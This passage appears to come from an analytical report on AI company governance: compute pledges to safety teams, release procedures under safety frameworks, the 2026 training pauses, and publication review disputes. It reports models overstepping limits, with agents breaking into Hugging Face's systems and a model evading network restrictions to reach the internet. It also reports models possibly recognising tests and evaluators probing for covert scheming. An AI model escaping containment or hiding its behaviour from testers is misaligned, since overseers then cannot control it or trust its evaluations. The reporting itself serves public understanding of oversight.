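Less than a year later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team had a far smaller allowance in the ordinary quarterly budget and that managers routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI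 did not answer Kahn's questions.

The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. According to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his standing in the company. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. But another source said the team had struggled from the start. If the five are right, the team suffered because it depended on one powerful sponsor, but if the trouble was there from the start, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge.

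Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported on posts in which Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then broke up the team of about 25 and moved its members to other research groups. Several other safety researchers left around the same time.

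Altman and Brockman replied on X, thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn understood this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theories about controlling future ones, though Superalignment's one prominent paper was itself a set of experiments. In the reply that Kahn quotes, Altman and Brockman do not say whether the team had received its 20%.

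Kahn's anonymous sources were close to the team, so they were likely to sympathise with it. They said they feared for their jobs or their shares, which would explain the anonymity. Their account matches Leike's signed one, which makes it very likely that the team was short of compute. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on the wording.

### What the 20% was a share of

A fifth of the compute a company has on one date becomes a smaller share of its total as it buys more. Suppose that OpenAI's total compute triples every year. This growth rate is an assumption, although Anthropic's spending on compute did triple in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The next table shows the pledge's share of the growing total under two readings that one of Kahn's sources mentioned. In the first, the team can use 20% of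 the July 2023 stock every year. In the second, it gets 5% of that stock each year for four years.

| Time after the pledge | Total compute (July 2023 = 1) | Share if the team gets 20% of the 2023 stock | Share if the team gets 5% of the 2023 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| One year | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Two years | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Three years | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

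After three years, a pledge of 20% of the compute OpenAI had at that point would have been 27 times as large as the pledge under the first of these readings. People who heard "20% of compute" in 2023 could have had a very different amount in mind from those who later had to budget for it. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it might cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

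The source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to count the 20%. Managers could have given the team 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth, but OpenAI closed it after ten months. On Kahn's evidence, the team received too little even under the first reading, but OpenAI could still argue that it had more time to deliver or that other teams' work counted.

In August 2024 Altman interpreted the pledge more broadly, writing on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. That could include testing and guardrails for products on sale, which the 2023 announcement had treated as separate from the new team's work. OpenAI published no count of this compute, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the broader promise. A pledge they could check would have to state how many hours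 of chip time OpenAI would provide each quarter and which teams could use them.

### The "code red" and exploratory research

Researchers outside safety have also lost arguments over compute at OpenAI. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 had just beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

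Researchers working on things other than language models were often refused compute, or given too little to test an idea properly. One former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". People working on the Sora video model and the DALL-E image model also felt neglected, although both were products with users. OpenAI closed the Sora app in 2026. Products that did little for ChatGPT evidently could not count on getting compute.

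The Financial Times linked three departures to the change, but the people who left had different complaints. Jerry Tworek's complaint was the most directly about resources. Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said the company's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff.

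The dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. According to people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Judging which approach will work is part of a chief scientist's job, but an idea that can't be tested without chips is at a disadvantage when the person judging it already favours another.

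Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. On their account, her problem was that people liked the product too much, which more chips might not have solved. She did not comment. The economist Tom Cunningham, who left in 2025, complained about independence, objecting to promotional work in his farewell message.

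OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' description. He said long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. The 2025 accounts fit part of his claim, since OpenAI spent much more on research and development than on serving customers. But they don't show how much of that spending went to long-term research, because they combine the cost of speculative experiments with the cost of training the next ChatGPT model.

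Chen and his critics may be counting different things. If he counts training large language models as foundational research, most compute could go to research while someone like Tworek gets very little. Hundreds of small projects could also run on few chips in total. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of its compute that goes to work outside its main language models.

Competition does give Altman a serious argument. A former employee told the Financial Times that OpenAI had less of "a luxury to slow down" because Google and Anthropic had stronger models. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thought the company's real advantage was its hundreds of millions of users, which is a reason to put ChatGPT first. By September 2026, according to The Korea Times, Anthropic was releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. This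 lends some support to Pachocki's preference for language models, but it doesn't show what Tworek's idea would have produced with more compute.

### Reorganisations at Google and Meta

Google and Meta fund their AI research largely from advertising revenue, so their laboratories do not have to raise money from investors. But both companies have moved researchers closer to products since ChatGPT appeared.

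Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, which both did basic research and competed for talent and chips. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Pichai said that pooling their people and computing resources would speed up progress. In 2024 he also gave Hassabis the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT. Hassabis now leads both the researchers who build the models and the staff who turn them into a chatbot, so he can settle many of their disputes before they reach Pichai.

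The merged laboratory produced Gemini 3, the model that prompted OpenAI's code red. Google had other advantages, including its own chips, so the model's success does not prove that the merger was responsible. It also does not show what happened to research that was not useful for Gemini.

Yann LeCun founded Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 to do open-ended research. In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg placed it inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and chose Alexandr Wang to run the division. Wang, who came from Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, told staff that FAIR's ideas would feed into Meta's large training runs. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, some of them at FAIR, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. Wang argued that smaller teams would decide faster. LeCun, who has long doubted that language models can lead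 to human-level intelligence, left soon afterwards to start a company based on a different approach.

Both companies moved their responsible AI staff as well. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and sent most of its members to the group building generative AI products, while insisting that it would keep investing in safety. Google moved similar teams into Google DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the people building the models. Such a move can give safety staff earlier access to a model and perhaps to the chips that run it, but their requests for compute and more time then go to a manager who is responsible for delivering a model.

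## Deciding when a model is released

Disagreements over how much time to allow for testing are sharpest just before a launch, when customers and investors are waiting for a model that a tester still has doubts about. Under the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, testers report what they find and more senior people decide.

### From test results to a launch

OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The rules cover models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model at the "High" level would make an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the "Critical"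 level could create an unprecedented danger. A launch then goes through five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because attackers may find ways around the refusals.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of senior staff from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
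3. If the model has reached the High level, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends a launch, more testing or stronger protections.
5. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision.

The advisory group can therefore argue against a launch but cannot stop it. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The directors can reverse the leaders' decisions, and have had this veto since the framework's first version in December 2023, which MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes.

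Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. It must also publish a separate analysis when it launches a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic's case rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same danger anyway.

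Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer formally comes closer to having a veto than any other safety official at these companies, because the officer is one of two people who must make the release decision and Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. But the officer does not have to be independent of the people who build the models. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, also helps oversee model development.

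The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before Google can release the model generally. An earlier version listed the lab's AGI Safety Council as an example of such a body.

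| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Specialists who draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, in practice by replacing the chief executive | Google, as the owner |
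| Who can change the rules | OpenAI's leaders, after advice from the group | The board, after consulting the Trust | Google |

A company's power to change its safety rules matters most when it has a model that may not meet them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate protections, and that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it found that its next flagship, Astra, might have reached that level in cyberattacks. By then it was already rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had some reason to wait, since nobody in 2025 could know which protections would work on a model that did not yet exist. But waiting meant that it had to write its strictest rules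 while it had a valuable model to launch.

Ordinary staff have some access to the evidence. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic must share each full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly edited version with most of the rest. Nearly everyone could see the full report until July 2026, but Anthropic now thinks some of the material is too sensitive for a company growing so fast. Staff at both companies can report breaches of the rules, and Anthropic's staff can do so anonymously. These rights are much more useful to an employee who thinks managers ignored the procedure than to one who thinks they followed it and made a bad decision.

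### The launch of GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. The launch was an early test of the company's first framework, which at the time allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk scored "medium" or lower once protections were in place.

That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date in advance and that safety staff felt pressed to hurry through the new tests. They had about a week for the tests meant to catch catastrophic risks. According to one of the newspaper's sources, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team agreed that the schedule had been too tight, but said that staff had completed the tests and that OpenAI was rethinking how to run them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but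 acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Both sides agree that the testers had little time, and nobody has shown that a longer test would have found a catastrophic danger in GPT-4o. The order of events is harder to defend, because a bad result in the final week would have forced someone to cancel a public launch, and the people running the tests knew this.

In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones and better methods. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing improved models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper checks.

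Even thorough tests can mislead if a model recognises them. Wang and Soni's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company also warned it may discover some abilities only after a launch, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". That possible expense gives commercial teams their own reason to support early testing. The reason is weaker in the last week before launch, when another week of tests has a definite cost and might find nothing.

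### What red teamers say about their employers

Testing also tends to come late outside the frontier companies. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming on generative AI systems or work closely with those who do. Eight worked inside technology companies, two for firms that test other companies' systems, two on government projects and five as university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience of the work.

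Testing often took place just before release, when the product was already built and its design was hard to change. Ren and colleagues attributed the problems partly to resistance and inertia in the organisations. One interviewee at an outside testing firm described how his team had got a system to invent news of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the results might work as social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the people who defend the system. When testers succeed, it reflects badly on their colleagues and often on the manager they share.

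Other testers had narrow instructions. A team at a social media company divided a list of keywords among its members and discussed only those words. Such a team can report that it has finished even if the worst risk involves a word that nobody listed. Eleven of the red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

The researchers found many interviewees through other interviewees, so the group may share particular grievances. Most interviewees at companies worked on applications such as online shopping, education and therapy. The study has no data on whether late testing led to more harm, and is best read as a description of how a product can be tested when the results are unlikely to change it. The GPT-4o accounts describe a similar problem at a company with far more money and a written procedure.

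### The delays of 2026

In 2026 the leading companies accepted much more expensive delays. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, along with much of the research connected with Astra or cyberattacks. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports.

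Glaese had gained her authority over safety only weeks earlier. Johannes Heidecke, who had led OpenAI's safety work, left in July, and OpenAI put the safety department under her, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in the development and launch of models. An executive in charge of both safety and research can make researchers wait for safety requirements, but she is also responsible for the research being delayed.

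A second halt followed on 20 September, when a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That makes a brief stop much less disruptive, so staff should find it easier to ask for one.

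At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow down releases. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

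Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside systems during evaluations. At the end of August it said it had paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers, roughly 3% of its workforce, off product work. Meta delayed a version of its Muse model, and in September Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns.

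| Delay | What stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model's escape from network restrictions |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety evaluations |
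| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments, for several weeks | Breaches of outside systems by its models |
| Meta, by September | The release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, by Zuckerberg's account |

Incidents clearly came before the September training halt and Anthropic's pause. Safety staff at both companies could have asked for the same measures in June, but it is hard to believe they would have got 11 days, because they would have been asking executives to give up weeks of progress over something that might happen.

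OpenAI's August pause is less clear. The company said it was not responding only to the breach, and its concern about Astra came from assessing what the model could do. The framework had a threshold for this case, so staff could point to a rule that OpenAI's leaders had approved. The breach had also made it very hard to argue that the danger was theoretical.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a safety team can delay a model without an incident to prompt it. OpenAI gave up a planned release after evaluators found problems. But it made this decision about a week after the second escape, while governments and customers were watching. It also had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and Altman had said that the company would not list its shares that year. A company loses less by holding back an improved version of a successful product than by holding back one it needs to catch up with a rival. A delay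 in a quiet year, when the company was behind, would be stronger evidence.

Meta's delay is weaker evidence of what safety staff can do, because the public explanation comes from the chief executive, Zuckerberg. He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the delay supported his argument that companies can be left to decide for themselves.

### Anthropic's changed commitment to pause

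Anthropic once had a stricter rule than any of its main rivals. In the 2024 version of its policy, it kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", and this applied whatever other companies did. A safety researcher at Anthropic could tell a commercial colleague that the company had already promised to wait, and that the only question left was whether the safeguards were adequate.

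In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. It cited a collective action problem, in which each company has too little reason to do alone what would be best if all of them did it. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

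Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress. The first situation is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections and Anthropic's own are worse.

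Anthropic's promises don't cover the case in which a rival is close behind and careless, which is when competition is fiercest and safety staff would most need a rule to point to. Anthropic also admits that it will often know too little about competitors to tell which case applies. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in other cases, and the policy says it "would strongly consider" doing so, but the decision is up to its executives.

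OpenAI has a similar but narrower exception. Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected that a competitor might act recklessly, whereas OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than that developer.

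Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would not stop the others. But a company that makes its restraint depend on its rivals makes it easier for them to do the same. The change also suited Anthropic commercially, as it was raising huge sums and would file for a stock market listing four months later. This does not show that the stated reason was false, but Anthropic's commercial staff had less reason than its safety staff to object to the new policy.

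Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals against which it publicly grades itself. The company says safety work needs this push because it can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments, so missing one would embarrass the company but would not delay a launch.

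After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also wrote that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It described safety work as costly, with unclear returns. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety.

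Contracts for computing power make it more expensive to slow down. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, when all the capacity it has ordered should be running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic paused training, it could still use the chips to serve customers, so some of the spending would not be wasted. But customers would gradually lose interest in an ageing model, and Anthropic would still owe the same amount.

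On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic addressed the apparent contradiction in its launch announcement. The company said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected companies to be able to train soon. This explanation is consistent with the revised policy, in which both promises to delay concern "highly capable" models. But it means that the call for a slowdown did not, by itself, give testers extra time with any model Anthropic was then selling.

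Anthropic also argues that it needs advanced models to make AI safer, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* treats as the central paradox of the prospectus. In a disagreement over a launch, this argument helps whoever wants to go ahead. Safety researchers may well agree, as Kaplan did in 2023. But they could run their experiments on a model the company uses only internally, so the argument is a much stronger reason to build a model than to sell one.

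On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the prospectus. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure (full statement in Hindustan Times). Taken literally, this is close to the promise the company dropped in February. The prospectus is the better guide to what the company has bound itself to do, because Anthropic's lawyers had to be able to defend every sentence of it. Amodei's statement would carry more weight if the board wrote it into the policy.

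### Lessons from risk officers at banks

Banks have faced a similar conflict for much longer. Traders and lenders earn bonuses on this year's profits, while a risk manager's warning may take a decade to prove right. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli asked whether giving risk managers more power helps.

"Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected the financial experience of the directors on the board's risk committee and how often the committee met. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it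 and performed better, and their shares fell less on their worst days. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets in the next.

The result suggests that a risk officer's rank matters, which reflects poorly on OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and its safety department reports to an executive who also oversees research. Anthropic would do better on some of the index's measures, because its risk officer has been a senior executive whose fortune matches the chief executive's. But that fortune comes from co-founding the company, so high pay is weak evidence of his independence.

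The study's evidence is limited even for banks, because a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, without the officer being the reason the loans are safer. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to address this, but could not assign risk officers to banks at random.

The comparison with AI companies is even less exact. Banks have decades of records of bad loans, while nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI models. Extreme losses at a bank also hurt its shareholders, so a good risk officer protects them. An AI company's safety staff may have to ask shareholders to pay to protect strangers. An officer who reported directly to the board would at least be harder for a product manager to overrule, but the directors would still have to care about those strangers.

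### Evaluators, auditors and insurers

Since September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to third-party evaluators, who have no bonuses tied to a launch. Amodei offered them the same access to models as Anthropic's employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

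ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named its first four evaluators in November. Apollo Research will look for models that might secretly work against their developers and judge whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the staff responsible.

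This access addresses late testing, because an evaluator who watches a training run can raise a concern months before OpenAI invites customers to a launch. OpenAI still decides whether to launch. The evaluators also give OpenAI's safety staff allies whose careers do not depend on OpenAI's managers, although a firm that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

Anthropic requires that external reviewers of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly complete report and publish their criticisms. But Anthropic has to hold a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers get the report within a week of its going to the board and have 30 days to comment.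 By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. Roughly once a year, it also commissions a check on whether it followed its procedures, but this would not reveal a bad decision if the procedures had been followed.

Government has begun to add pressure. OpenAI linked its choice of evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois requires audits by state law, so a company cannot drop them by revising its own policy. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".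 Such a lawsuit can make internal test results public, but usually years after the launch.

An insurer would have its own money at risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can make a company safer by charging more for risky behaviour, inspecting its practices or refusing to cover it. He expects this to work best for catastrophes that harm people who are not customers, since customers' complaints do little to prevent those. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurance can make firms careless and that insurers sometimes underprice to win business. He thinks a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments require the leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes. If one did appear, a safety team that wanted another month of testing could show the sales department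 what launching sooner would cost.

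## Deciding what researchers may publish

Researchers at AI companies normally need permission, through a process called publication review, before they submit a paper to a conference or post it online. A published paper earns researchers credit from colleagues elsewhere and helps them find their next job, but most of the harm falls on the company if the paper gives away a method or puts off customers.

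### Who reads a draft, and what can stop it

Google's procedure in 2020 is unusually well documented because Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced two internal emails about a disputed paper. Google wanted two weeks to review a draft before submission. The review was done by a "cross functional team" that was not limited to researchers. The people who wrote the disputed paper had also alerted the company's public relations and policy staff.

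Reviewers at an AI company can object to a draft on four main grounds, and each objection can usually be resolved without stopping the paper.

| Ground | What the company fears | A milder remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Rivals copy a method | Delay the paper, or leave out the method |
| Security | Attackers use the findings | Wait until engineers have fixed the flaw, or leave out the details |
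| Legal exposure | The paper reveals personal data or becomes evidence in a lawsuit | Remove the data and any claim the authors cannot support |
| Reputation | Customers, investors or governments think less of the company | Publish a reply |

A company can often justify withholding a finding on several grounds. If a researcher discovers a simple prompt that gets weapons advice out of a model, a paper about it could help attackers, hint at how the company trained the model, and give a plaintiff something to quote in court. It would also embarrass the sales staff. A reviewer who worries mainly about sales can truthfully give security as the reason for objecting.

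Outsiders can rarely check why a company held back a paper. They see neither the draft nor the reviewers' comments, and often don't know the paper existed. Staff who do know have promised confidentiality, and OpenAI's exit agreements also once barred former staff from criticising the company.

### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. With colleagues and outside researchers, she wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. In a draft obtained by VentureBeat, they asked who benefits from such models, who is harmed and whether a model can be too big. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Google was already using a large language model to power parts of its search results.

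Google told the authors to withdraw the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff on 3 December 2020. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers then found that it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more efficient and less biased.

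Gebru had described the review differently in an email to colleagues. She had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it. For two months they only asked for updates. Then, with about two and a half hours' notice, her manager's manager called her to a meeting and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who wrote them. She says she answered them in detail and Google ignored her.

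Both accounts of the timing may be true, since managers can know about a project for months and still receive the final draft late. Dean learned of the paper from Gebru that autumn, according to later reporting quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. But lateness doesn't explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn once the reviewers had read it. Papers often lack relevant references, and authors normally fix this by adding them. An academic who read the submitted paper called it "middle of the road". Dean may have sincerely thought the paper was poor, but his objections were better reasons to ask for a revision than a withdrawal.

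Gebru asked Google to name everyone Dean had consulted and to give her their exact feedback. According to Dean, she said she would leave if Google refused, and he accepted her resignation. She says she never offered to resign. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she returned. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and many outside researchers accused the company of protecting its business. The emails do not prove that motive, but Google could not easily rebut the accusation because it kept the reviewers' identities and their critique secret.

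### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The laboratory had also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a more serious accusation from former researchers, that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

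DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

An embargo is a reasonable way to protect a trade secret, because Google gets a head start and the researchers still get credit later. It is much harder to justify for a poor test result, which gives rivals nothing to copy. Security could be a good reason to withhold a paper about a flaw in OpenAI's model until OpenAI had fixed it. But nobody has published a list of the affected papers, so the accusation relies on unnamed sources.

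The rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reports that a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, according to Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers move. Zeki's researchers noticed that the losses grew as the publication rules tightened, and think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. But Anthropic's rapidly rising share price gave people another good reason to move.

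### Policy and economic research at OpenAI

Miles Brundage gave a first-hand account of review at OpenAI in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, published in October 2024. He had been head of policy research and then an adviser on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. He said he left because he wanted more time and freedom to publish on topics he thought important, wanted to be less biased, and had done much of what he set out to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

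Brundage wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes the end of that remark as an earlier complaint about harsh review, but omits the start of the sentence, where Brundage calls some limits on publishing reasonable in industry and mentions that he helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules. He attributed his difficulty to the company's high profile, which meant that its work was reviewed "from so many different angles". He did not accuse OpenAI of hiding a finding. His statement is good evidence that review had become a burden for policy researchers, but it doesn't show what the reviewers stopped.

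As Brundage left, OpenAI moved its economic research team from his group to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The team studied whether AI would put people out of work. By late 2025 Chatterji was reporting to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who also directs the company's lobbying.

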